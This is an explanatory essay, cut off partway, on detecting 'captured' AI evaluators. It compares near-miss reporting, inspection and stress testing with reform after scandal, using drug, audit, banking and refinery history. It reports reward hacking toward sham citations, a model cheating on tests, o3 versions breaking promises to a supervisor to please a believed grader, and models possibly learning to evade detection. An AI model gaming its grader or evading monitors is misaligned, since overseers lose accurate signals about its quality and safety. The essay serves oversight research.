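# Finding captured AI evaluators before they cause harm: near-miss reporting, inspection and stress testing compared with reform after scandal

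## What a captured evaluator is and why its failure is hard to see

An AI evaluator is any person, organisation or model whose judgment decides whether an AI system or its output counts as good or safe. Developers rely on evaluators to train systems and to decide whether to release them. Buyers, investors and regulators rely on them too, since few outsiders can examine a model themselves. A captured evaluator is one whose judgments have come to serve the party or the model it judges. The term comes from the study of regulation, where "regulatory capture" means that an agency has come to serve the industry it oversees.

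Capture is worse than an ordinary fault because it removes the means of noticing faults. A captured evaluator gives good marks to a poor model that a sound evaluator would mark down, and people who later rely on the evaluation often see only the marks.

### How AI systems depend on evaluators

The dependence begins in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences from raters, the evaluators who score individual outputs, typically by asking them to pick the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that estimates, as a number, how much a rater would like an answer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language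 model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is needed because people read too slowly to score all these answers themselves. Its scores for new answers are guesses based on a limited number of human choices, which is why Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

Developers can also use a language model, called a model grader, to score answers directly, often against a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer must contain. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of training feedback when answers cannot be checked automatically. Whether a person or a model produces the score, developers use it to judge how good the model being trained is, and the training algorithm uses it to change that model. An error in the score therefore affects both the assessment of the current model and the next version.

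Ordinary users are evaluators too. On the public leaderboard Arena, they compare two answers and vote, and their votes rank the models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how published scores affect buyers, funders and developers. Buyers use the scores as a proxy for qualities they cannot check, funders move money towards high scorers, and developers adjust their training in response.

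Before a release, developers do much of the safety testing themselves. According to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house but also used outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that such testers receive early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and apply their own methods to questions such as whether it could help with a cyberattack. Developers have recently begun to give some of these testers closer access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive access like an employee's. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and three other organisations that would work inside the company. One of them is sending six people for four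 months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

### Capture by dependence

Capture by dependence occurs when an evaluator favours the party it judges because that party pays it, chooses it or can dismiss it. Suppose a small testing firm earns most of its income from one AI developer. The firm makes 200 attempts to get the developer's new model to help break into a computer network, and 12 succeed. The developer's engineers object that five of the 12 are unrealistic, and they have a point about two. Nobody lies or takes a bribe, but the contract comes up for renewal next month and the firm reclassifies all five as failures, which cuts the success rate from 6 per cent to 3.5 per cent. When its staff write the next round of tests, they leave out that kind of attempt because it caused so much argument.

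The conditions for capture are easy to find. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), assessors who hope for access to a developer's next model have a reason to avoid findings that would damage their relationship with that developer. Dave and colleagues use "evaluator capture" only for dependence on revenue, and compare it with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the issuers whose securities they rated.

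Pay that depends on the findings is only the crudest form of capture. OpenAI states that it never makes payment to outside assessors contingent on their findings, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, demands the same of every developer. The letter also asks for funding that continues after an unfavorable report. The second request is harder to meet, because the next contract can depend on the findings even when the present one does not.

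Dependence alone does not prove capture. METR (2026) began its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said this review had changed none of its conclusions, but warned that the public should not rely on the work as formal oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. Without that note, readers could not have known that METR's independence was limited.

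### Capture by optimization

Capture by optimization requires no pressure on the evaluator at all. It occurs when training on an evaluator's approval teaches a model what wins approval, the evaluator's mistakes included. Suppose that a company trains a model to answer questions about home repairs, and a model grader scores each answer from 0 to 1. The model gives three kinds of answer:

- Sound answers are plain and right (true quality 0.9, grader's score 0.7).
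- Vague answers are of some use (true quality 0.6, grader's score 0.5).
- Sham answers cite, with great confidence, a clause of the building code that does not exist (true quality 0.2, grader's score 0.9). The grader rewards citations and has no means of looking them up.

Before training, 49 per cent of answers are sound, 49 per cent vague and 2 per cent sham. The example adapts one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which gives the rule for how training shifts such shares:

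$$\text{new share} \propto \text{old share} \times e^{\,\text{score}/\lambda}$$

The smaller λ is, the harder the training pushes towards a high score. With the invented figures above, the rule produces these results:

| Pressure of training | Sham answers | Answers the grader scores below 0.6 | Grader's average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 49% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
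| Light (λ = 0.2) | 8% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Medium (λ = 0.1) | 21% | 9% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Heavy (λ = 0.05) | 69% | 1% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Light training improves the true quality of the answers, but further training lowers it to little more than half its starting level, while the grader's average score rises at every step. The grader never changed, and it gave a sham answer 0.9 throughout. This can happen even if the model has no information about its grader, because the training rule makes any high-scoring answer more common. A check before training would have found little wrong with the grader, because it ranked the two common kinds of answer correctly and the third rarely came up. A statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), makes the general point that a reward model can fit the human data well and still fail once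 it becomes the target.

A legal-reasoning model failed in the same way in *Better Call Reward* (2026). Its training score rose while its accuracy on 320 questions kept out of training fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only 4. Its answers grew by 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. The decline began early in the 476-step run. Between steps 15 and 45, the training score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller set of questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. Human judges don't reliably prevent this problem. An experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that raters approve more wrong answers after such training, and the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in 2025 had done well in trials with users.

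Selection can have a milder version of the same effect without any training. A developer that submits many versions of a model and publishes only the best result benefits from luck in the scores. With N tries, the best score is roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average, where σ is the spread of the scores. Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Dave and colleagues cite simulations in which testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

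Some models act on beliefs about what their grader rewards, though capture does not require this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other's, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the grader in its documents rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Beliefs about the grader had come to influence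 the model's choices more during training, though nobody had intended this.

### Telling capture from ordinary error

Every evaluator makes mistakes, and most have nothing to do with capture. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button fails good answers about as often as he passes bad ones. A rater who knows no chemistry makes mistakes on chemistry no matter who built the model. Two competent evaluators may disagree because they weigh caution and usefulness differently, but each would apply the same weights to a rival's product. A captured evaluator's errors, by contrast, tend to benefit the party being judged. A single verdict can hardly show this pattern, and detecting it takes many verdicts and some independent knowledge of the right answers.

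Even a biased grader can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a grader that adds the same constant to every score. The ranking of answers stays correct, so selecting the highest-scoring answers does no damage, though the constant would still matter to a release decision with a fixed pass mark. The error becomes harmful when it favours one kind of behaviour over another, because optimization then produces more of that behaviour. Incompetence also turns into capture this way. The home-repair grader's blind spot affected 2 answers in 100 until training made such answers more common.

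A developer wants a high score for usefulness and usually a low one for dangerous abilities. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator's judgment. METR estimates how long a software task can take a human before a model's success rate falls to 50%, and this model often cheated on the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if those attempts were excluded. METR published all three figures and considered none robust. Honest evaluators could disagree about which method to use, but if an evaluator's choices matched the developer's wishes for model after model, that would be a reason for suspicion.

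### Why the dashboard shows progress

An organisation that trains or tests AI systems tracks a few figures, such as the average score, the share of outputs that pass and the number of problems on file. All of them come from the evaluator, so if it is captured, a manager may see progress in the figures when the system has not improved. If the home-repair grader files a complaint about every answer it scores below 0.6, complaints fall from 49 per cent of answers to about 1 per cent while the answers get worse. At the testing firm, the count of successful attacks falls by five with no change in the model.

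Real progress produces the same chart, which is the central difficulty. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that if human reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the review may be ceremonial. They are concerned with failures that "degrade correction", meaning they weaken the people and institutions that would have caught the error.

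METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It found the openness of the misbehaviour partly reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI could catch worse. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection. Højmark and colleagues explain that observation alone cannot settle the matter, because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal for as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, somebody has to change the conditions, as those researchers did when they altered the models' beliefs. Once the grader starts to reward the wrong thing, a judgment independent of the grader can also expose the difference.

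### Near misses and indicators

Physically dangerous industries have long looked for warning signs before anyone is injured. One such sign is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. It would be a near miss if a grader passed a medical model that recommends wrong doses, and an engineer who happened to be trying the model out noticed the evening before release.

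A lagging indicator counts harm already done, and a leading indicator changes before harm occurs, early enough to act on. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), guidance from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, describes a car assembly line where trips and falls hurt 22 workers in a year. The number of falls is the lagging indicator, and how often workers clear tools and air hoses off the floor is the leading one. For an AI evaluator, the number of people harmed by models it approved is a lagging indicator. The share of its approvals that an independent second review overturns can be a leading indicator if that review happens before release.

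Safety specialists disagree about whether near misses are leading or lagging indicators. Business Insurance's *Leading or lagging, near misses indicate workplace safety risks* (2016) found that some treat them as a record of past exposure and others as a warning of future injuries. Much of the dispute goes away once we specify which event the indicator should precede, because a near miss comes after the evaluator's failure but before the harm. The number of reports is harder to interpret because it falls both when near misses become rarer and when people stop reporting them. The trade magazine Safety+Health counts unreported near misses as a sign of a weak safety culture.

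Those responsible for AI evaluators can respond to the risk of capture in four ways. They can wait for a scandal and reform the evaluator once harm has made its failure public. They can give people who notice near misses a confidential way to report them. They can inspect the evaluator's past work by having someone independent redo a sample of it and compare the verdicts. Or they can stress-test the evaluator under conditions worse than today's, such as a model trained hard against it, to find out whether its judgment remains sound.

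## What waiting for a scandal achieves and what it costs

Waiting for a scandal needs no budget or new institution, so it happens by default. Usually, a product or firm harms people, the press reports the harm, legislators hold an inquiry, and they pass a law. Public attention then moves elsewhere, while the firms under the new law keep working on its details. Three American reforms show how much this process can achieve and what its drawbacks are.

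### Drugs, 1962

Pregnant women in Europe, Canada and elsewhere took the sedative thalidomide for morning sickness, and thousands of their children were born with shortened or missing limbs. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug without better safety data. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, however, the company seeking approval had sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, and 17 American babies were born with deformities linked to it.

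The reform had begun for other reasons. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in 1959 because he thought patients paid too much for drugs and advertisements misled them. According to the history *Orphans in the Market*, his bill lacked support in the Senate until the tragedy. The FDA drafted new safety provisions, and the bill lost most of its provisions on price competition before both houses passed it unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October 1962.

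Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer could sell a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days. The new law required FDA approval before any sale, and manufacturers had to prove through controlled clinical studies that a drug worked. People in trials had to give informed consent. The law also provided for regular FDA inspections of factories and required the agency to review whether the drugs it had cleared since 1938 were effective.

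The remedy did not match the disaster well. The old law had already kept thalidomide off the American market, and no one was complaining that the drug didn't work as a sedative. Its distribution to 1,200 doctors did expose a real gap, since companies could give unapproved drugs to qualified investigators with little more than a label. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and blames it for entrenching animal tests that would have missed thalidomide's danger, because the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. That is too harsh, because the law's main demand was good trials in people. Herder (2023), in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, argues more carefully that a reform built around one notorious drug can overlook institutional problems that existed before the drug and persist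 after the reform.

The demand for proof has lasted more than 60 years, though Congress and the FDA have created faster routes that avoid parts of it. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that more than one in ten new approvals since 1992 has relied on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a laboratory value that is used in place of the benefit patients want.

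### Auditing, 2002

The accounting scandals are closer to the problem of captured evaluators, because an auditor judges the company that pays it. Arthur Andersen audited both the energy company Enron, which collapsed in late 2001, and the telecommunications company WorldCom, which went bankrupt in July 2002 and cost its stockholders over $180 billion. According to the SEC Historical Society, Enron alone would have produced only a modest law. WorldCom's accounting disclosure on 25 June 2002, a falling stock market and the coming elections overcame resistance to a stronger one. Representative Michael Oxley, who had sponsored a milder bill, worried that "summary executions would get about 85 votes in the Senate right now". The Senate approved the final text 99 to 0, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July.

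The Congressional Record (2002) shows that the Senate's banking committee had approved the stronger bill by 17 votes to 4 a week before WorldCom's disclosure. As with Kefauver's hearings, the disaster increased support for a reform that was already under way.

The Act ended the audit profession's self-regulation and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and can discipline them. Companies also had to report on their internal controls, such as requiring two signatures for large payments, and the auditors of larger companies had to give an opinion on that report. Coates (2025) told Congress in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* that corrections of published accounts first became more frequent, because audits improved, and then less frequent, because the accounts improved. Judged by the first years' figures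 alone, the reform would have seemed to be making accounts worse.

The costs fell hardest on small companies. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 research papers and found that these costs had declined over time and as regulators changed how they applied the Act. It also found the Act and its institutions almost intact after a decade. The audit regulator was weakened in 2025 and 2026, more than 20 years after the scandals.

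### Banking, 2010

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, nearly two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The act put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under closer supervision, including regular stress tests. It set up a bureau to protect consumers of financial products, and its "Volcker rule" stopped banks from trading securities on their own account. It also required regulators to restrain bonuses that reward reckless risk-taking.

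The provision on bonuses stayed in the statute, but no bank had to follow it, according to *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018). Regulators published a draft rule in 2011 under which each large bank's board would decide which employees, apart from the senior executives, could cause the bank a serious loss. Only those employees would face delayed or recoverable bonuses, so a bank had a strong reason to name few of them. The industry resisted even this draft, and the regulators never adopted it. They circulated a new version in 2016 and dropped the project after the change of administration.

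### Does a crisis make good law?

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues that such laws can pass almost only after a crisis. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson's reasoning. A few banks with a great deal at stake organise easily, whereas millions of depositors and investors, each with a little at stake, do not, so the banks win most contests over regulation. After a crisis, public anger makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise the scattered majority. Once the anger subsides, the banks regain their advantage. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls the result the "Regulatory Sine Curve", in which a strong statute is followed by half-hearted implementation, weak enforcement and finally partial repeal.

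Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* that legislators in a crisis must act before anyone knows what went wrong, so they adopt ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. The many veto points in American government then make the mistakes hard to remove. Large firms can even come to defend a bad rule, because complying with it costs them less than it costs a newcomer. According to The Regulatory Review, Romano proposes giving every crisis law an expiry date and a compulsory review after five or six years.

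*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) tests part of this by counting binding words, such as "shall" and "must", in 25 important American banking statutes passed between 1927 and 2010. The ten statutes passed during a crisis or within two years of one contained an average of 1,220 such words, compared with 339 for the other fifteen. They also contained almost three times as many words that create conditions and exceptions, such as "if" and "unless". The same count for banking regulations rose from 1915 to 2015, with a few short dips. Romano considers this sustained rise at odds with Coffee's curve.

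The counts support Romano on how much crisis legislation there is and how complicated it becomes. They don't show whether it is badly designed, and she says herself that more regulation need not be bad policy. They also don't refute Coffee, whose curve is partly about enforcement. A regulator can stop enforcing a rule that remains in law, and the bonus provision added binding words to the statute book but restrained no bonuses. Romano acknowledges lax enforcement but sees no feasible way to measure it over a century. Fifteen of the 25 statutes on her list passed in quiet times, which is evidence against the strongest version of Coffee's claim, although those statutes were much weaker by her measure and some of them loosened the rules.

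### The rollback of 2018

Romano's figures stop in 2015, so a later law can be used to test both theories. In May 2018 Congress passed the *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act*, which raised the size at which most of the stricter supervision automatically applies to a bank, from $50 billion to $250 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *S. 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks*, the threshold for stress tests by the Federal Reserve rose from $50 billion to $100 billion, and the threshold for stress tests that banks run on themselves rose from $10 billion to $250 billion. Banks between $100 billion and $250 billion would still face the Federal Reserve's tests, but only periodically.

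Coffee's theory explains the timing well. Eight years had passed, and the banks had a strong view on where such a threshold should be, while few voters had any. Congress cut back the stress-testing provision, which Coffee considers perhaps the most useful in Dodd-Frank. He also points out that the new law freed companies the size of Countrywide, the largest subprime mortgage lender before 2008, from the stricter rules.

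But the law also supports some of Romano's criticism. Coffee himself grants that $50 billion was probably too low, and the rollback had support in both parties. Congress had picked a poor number in a hurry, as Romano would expect, and took eight years to change it. Even then, it only partly reversed the reform. A House version that would have repealed the Volcker rule failed in the Senate, and most of Dodd-Frank survived.

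The two theories together explain the episode better than either does alone. A hasty law contains arbitrary numbers, which give the industry a respectable reason to reopen it once the public has stopped watching. Coffee took comfort in 2012 that flaws in crisis laws usually disappear later in the cycle. The 2018 correction may have gone too far, and he suspects that the $250 billion threshold is too high. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 with $212 billion in assets, was outside the regular tests, though Bank Director's *Bank Failures Reveal Stress Testing Gaps* (2023) noted that the official scenarios had mostly left out the rising interest rates that ruined it.

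Romano's expiry dates would have forced a review that exposed the poor threshold sooner. But that review would have come around 2016, when the banks were organised and the public was not, and whether a review improves a law depends on who takes part.

### When waiting is tolerable

Waiting for a scandal is tolerable if people can see the harm, trace it to its cause and survive it, and if the resulting reform lasts. Most of these conditions are usually hard to meet when an AI rater has been captured.

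Thalidomide's harm was visible at birth, but the harm from the home-repair grader that rewarded invented building codes is harder to notice. A homeowner receives a confident answer, has a wall built to match it and is satisfied. If the wall fails an inspection three years later, he may well blame the builder. Meanwhile, the grader's rising scores make an occasional complaint look like an exception. Some failures are much easier to see. When OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o, users noticed the change in tone almost at once.

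Tracing a harm to its cause is largely a matter of numbers. The Australian doctor William McBride connected thalidomide with birth defects in 1961 because, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, the rate of malformations was 1.5 per cent in general and up to 20 per cent among the children of women who had taken the drug. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people that a study needs in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a difference:

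$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference between the two rates and p̄ is their average. With McBride's figures, about 45 births in each group are enough, and a single clinic could see that many. Now suppose a captured rater leads a model to give slightly worse medical advice, and the rate of some complication among its users rises from 1.5 to 1.8 per cent. By the same formula, detecting this increase requires about 29,000 people in each group. It also requires a comparison group that did not use the model, and people who choose not to use it may differ in other ways. A developer could solve that problem by randomly assigning users to two versions and following both groups, but outsiders can't.

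Firmly linking the harm to the model does not show that the grader was at fault. The bad advice might come from the text the model first learned from, its instructions or the feedback in training. Investors knew whom to ask about WorldCom because an auditor signs the accounts, but the public sees nothing signed by a model grader. Investigators could still trace the fault if the developer had kept the grader's scores for each training run, because they could then check whether the grader had rewarded the bad answers.

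Whether a harm is survivable depends on what the evaluator was judging. American investors as a group survived WorldCom, and societies survived thalidomide, though it disabled thousands of children. A rater who prefers flattery mostly causes annoyance and some bad decisions. The testing firm that reclassified five successful attacks was helping to decide whether a model could safely be released. If such a firm is wrong, the first visible sign may be an attack on a hospital. Withdrawing the model afterwards does not undo the attack, and a developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot withdraw it at all.

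Reform after a scandal may not last. Coffee argues that Dodd-Frank wore away faster than the laws of the 1930s because the danger was abstract, the villains were indistinct, and almost everyone liked the easy credit that the rules restricted. Faulty training feedback is at least as abstract, and the people who would have to stay angry for reform to last may like the product. A repair can also be too narrow, as Herder warns about drugs. If a developer teaches the home-repair grader to look up building codes and then trains as hard as before, the model will drift towards whatever the grader still can't check.

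But for faults that users notice and dislike, reform after scandal probably works well, and an elaborate warning system would be a waste of money. AI products reach millions of people, who complain in public within hours, and a developer can restore the previous version of a model in days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, without waiting for a legislature to act. The developer can also turn each embarrassment into a permanent test that later models must pass. A company that deliberately released early and corrected quickly would have many small scandals that each did little damage, and it might learn more from them than from any inspection.

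The reply fails where users never learn of the fault, where somebody else bears the harm, and where users like the fault, as in the trials of the flattering model. Complaints also become a form of rating. If a developer trains its models to reduce complaints, it rewards good answers but also bad answers that nobody notices, and those bad answers become more common for the same reason that the sham citations did. A fall in the number of small scandals could then mean that the remaining faults are ones users can't see.

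### What people build after a disaster

Most early-warning systems began with a disaster, so early warning and reform after scandal are not simple rivals. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* recounts how Britain responded to thalidomide by setting up a committee on drug safety and the "yellow card" scheme for reporting adverse reactions. Enron and WorldCom led to the inspection of American auditors, Dodd-Frank made bank stress tests a regular duty, and aviation's confidential reporting system followed a crash. Public anger after such events also produced narrower rules, such as an arbitrary threshold or a ban on one practice. These rules mostly guard against a repeat of the last failure, whereas a reporting scheme or an inspectorate can also find faults that nobody has thought of yet.

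Which of these follows a disaster depends a good deal on what was ready beforehand. Kefauver had spent three years on drug regulation before the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes, and the Senate's audit bill had already passed its committee when WorldCom confessed. If hurried legislators adopt ready-made solutions, as Romano complains, it matters who made them and whether anyone has tested them. People who want independent checks on AI evaluators can draft the rules now and try them on a small scale with willing developers. That would be worth doing even if no law followed, because an inspection may catch a fault that would otherwise cause a scandal.

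## Choosing measures that change before harm does

Catching a captured evaluator before a scandal requires deciding what to monitor. Safety specialists have argued over this choice for almost a century, mostly about factories and refineries. One of their most popular methods, counting small accidents to predict large ones, badly misled an oil company.

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, an American pioneer of workplace safety, published a ratio that became famous. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* gives it as follows: out of 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. People usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. The ratio seems to offer an easy early warning, because major injuries are too rare at any one plant to show a trend, while minor ones are common enough to track.

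The ratio of injuries to deaths varies considerably between groups of workers. *Motivations for Incident Reporting* gives figures for American railways from 1997 to 2000, when employees suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 injuries, or one death for every 284 injuries. Contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or one for every 47. Applying the employees' ratio to the contractors' injuries would have predicted only about 5 deaths. Contractors may have done more dangerous work or reported fewer of their injuries, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

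A more serious objection is that minor accidents help predict major ones only where the same fault produces both. Many readers took the triangle to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones in general, a misreading that Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, traces through the work of the safety researcher Andrew Hale. A loose hose on the floor can cause a bruise or a broken neck, so a manager can learn something about the risk of broken necks from a count of bruises, but nothing about a corroding pipe.

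The evidence on shared causes is mixed. Early data from the Dutch chemical industry suggested that small and large events have the same causes, but an analysis of 165 confidential reports from Scottish railways suggested otherwise. Technical faults made up 21 per cent of the causes of near misses, such as a train that slid past its platform, but only 1 per cent of the causes of unsafe acts, such as a driver's departure from the braking-test procedure. Organisational and managerial causes made up 30 per cent for near misses and 54 per cent for unsafe acts. A railway that studied only its near misses would have spent too much on equipment and too little on management.

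### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for over three hours without letting any out. According to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, the liquid at one point stood 158 feet high while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, the liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

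BP's executives relied on a faulty measure of safety, the rate of personal injuries. In July 2004 the Texas City refinery reported its "best ever" rate to a visiting chief executive. BP's formula gave a death no more weight than any other recordable injury. Incidents in which materials escaped containment at the plant rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked this figure but did not act on it. Senior executives considered intervening at the refinery but held back because the injury rate had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

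The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which means the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions rather than of falls and vehicle accidents. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* found that firms in the industry typically relied on personal injury data at the time.

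The Baker Panel also criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks the problem was instead that the injury rate measured the wrong hazard. He remarks that no airline would judge the safety of its flights by its staff's injury rate. Losses of containment are also recorded only after they happen, but they were frequent enough to show a trend and came from the same hazard as the explosion.

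Even the right count would have missed incidents that staff did not report. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid rose above the range of the tower's level instrument in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and the operators reported none of these cases. According to the refinery's own business plan for 2005, staff did not report every incident "in fear of consequences".

### What a leading indicator must do

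BP's experience suggests several tests for a measure that is supposed to give early warning about an evaluator.

An indicator must have a causal link to the harm. Raters' spelling mistakes are easy to count, but they do not let dangerous outputs through. The false approval rate, the share of bad outputs that an evaluator passes as good, has a causal link because each false approval brings a bad output one step closer to a user.

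The indicator must also change early enough for someone to act. Suppose a developer samples a grader's verdicts once a month, takes two weeks to review them and another week to decide what to do. A fault that begins just after one check can last more than seven weeks. If the developer trains a new model version every four weeks, the faulty grader will have shaped at least one version before the developer acts. In the legal-reasoning experiment described earlier, the damage was clear after 45 training steps, so only a check every few steps would have helped.

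Sensitivity is the chance that the indicator raises an alarm when the evaluator is captured. It has to be weighed against false alarms, which can outnumber true ones even when the indicator is good. If 20 of 1,000 monthly checks involve a captured evaluator, an indicator that detects 90 per cent of captured evaluators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones will raise 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Managers can tolerate this if each alarm leads to an afternoon of re-checking, but they will soon find reasons to ignore alarms if each one halts a release.

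Automated monitoring of AI systems has trouble on both counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that frequent alerts burden the people who must sort them. It also cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents.

Finally, an indicator must be independent of whatever anyone is optimizing. The home-repair grader's complaint count fails this test because the model is trained to win the approval of the same grader that files the complaints. A check also loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to pick the best of many model versions.

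It is hard to keep measures of people's work separate from their rewards, because people tend to neglect a measure that nobody is rewarded for. BP tracked the share of process-safety tasks completed on time. In 2003 it dropped this measure from its bonus formula, and the share fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004. But staff at Texas City also ticked off start-up steps they had not carried out, so a bonus for completed tasks might mainly have led staff to tick off more tasks without doing them. The Baker Panel nevertheless recommended tying pay to safety indicators. For AI evaluators, a sensible compromise would be to reward managers for fixing the faults that a check finds, and to have the check done by someone who gains nothing from a good result.

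Separating measures of activity from measures of results also helps. Hopkins contrasts the share of alarms that a plant tests on schedule with the share that fail the test. A plant can test every alarm on time and find half of them broken. Similarly, re-checking graders every month shows only that a developer is diligent. The developer learns about the graders from the share of verdicts that the re-checks overturn.

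### How the nuclear regulator weighs a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how close each near miss came to disaster, whereas a simple count treats them all alike. It set up its accident sequence precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

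The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the procedure. Nuclear power plants must report certain events to the regulator, and a contractor screens out about 85 per cent of the reports. An analyst examines the rest more closely and, where necessary, uses a computer model of the plant, which contains the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core and the probability of each failure. The analyst marks whatever failed as failed and leaves the other equipment with its usual chance of failing. The model then calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that an event like this one would have ended in core damage.

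Suppose, as a simplified example, that a plant's core is damaged only if outside power and two emergency generators all fail, and that each generator independently fails one time in 50. If a storm cuts the outside power, the conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. If one generator is already out of service for repair, the probability is 1 in 50. The storm did no damage in either case, but damage was 50 times more likely in the second.

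When an inspection finds broken equipment although nothing has gone wrong, the analyst works out how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a generator fails its monthly test, the fault may date back to the last test it passed. Similarly, when a grader fails a check, it makes sense to suspect all its verdicts since the last check it passed.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, with a higher bar for some reactor shutdowns. It calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000, and reports significant ones to Congress. At the Catawba plant in 1996, an electrical fault cut off outside power, and one of the emergency generators could not deliver power for almost two and a half hours. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists'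 *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC estimated in 1982 that another fire that disabled as much equipment as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant would have a 39 per cent chance of damaging the core.

These probabilities make it possible to add up near misses of different kinds. Suppose that events of type *i* happen *f<sub>i</sub>* times a year on average, and that each has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of ending in harm. On average, *f<sub>i</sub>p<sub>i</sub>* of them will do so. Averages can be added even when the events influence one another, so the total is

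$$\text{expected harms per year} = \sum_i f_i\,p_i$$

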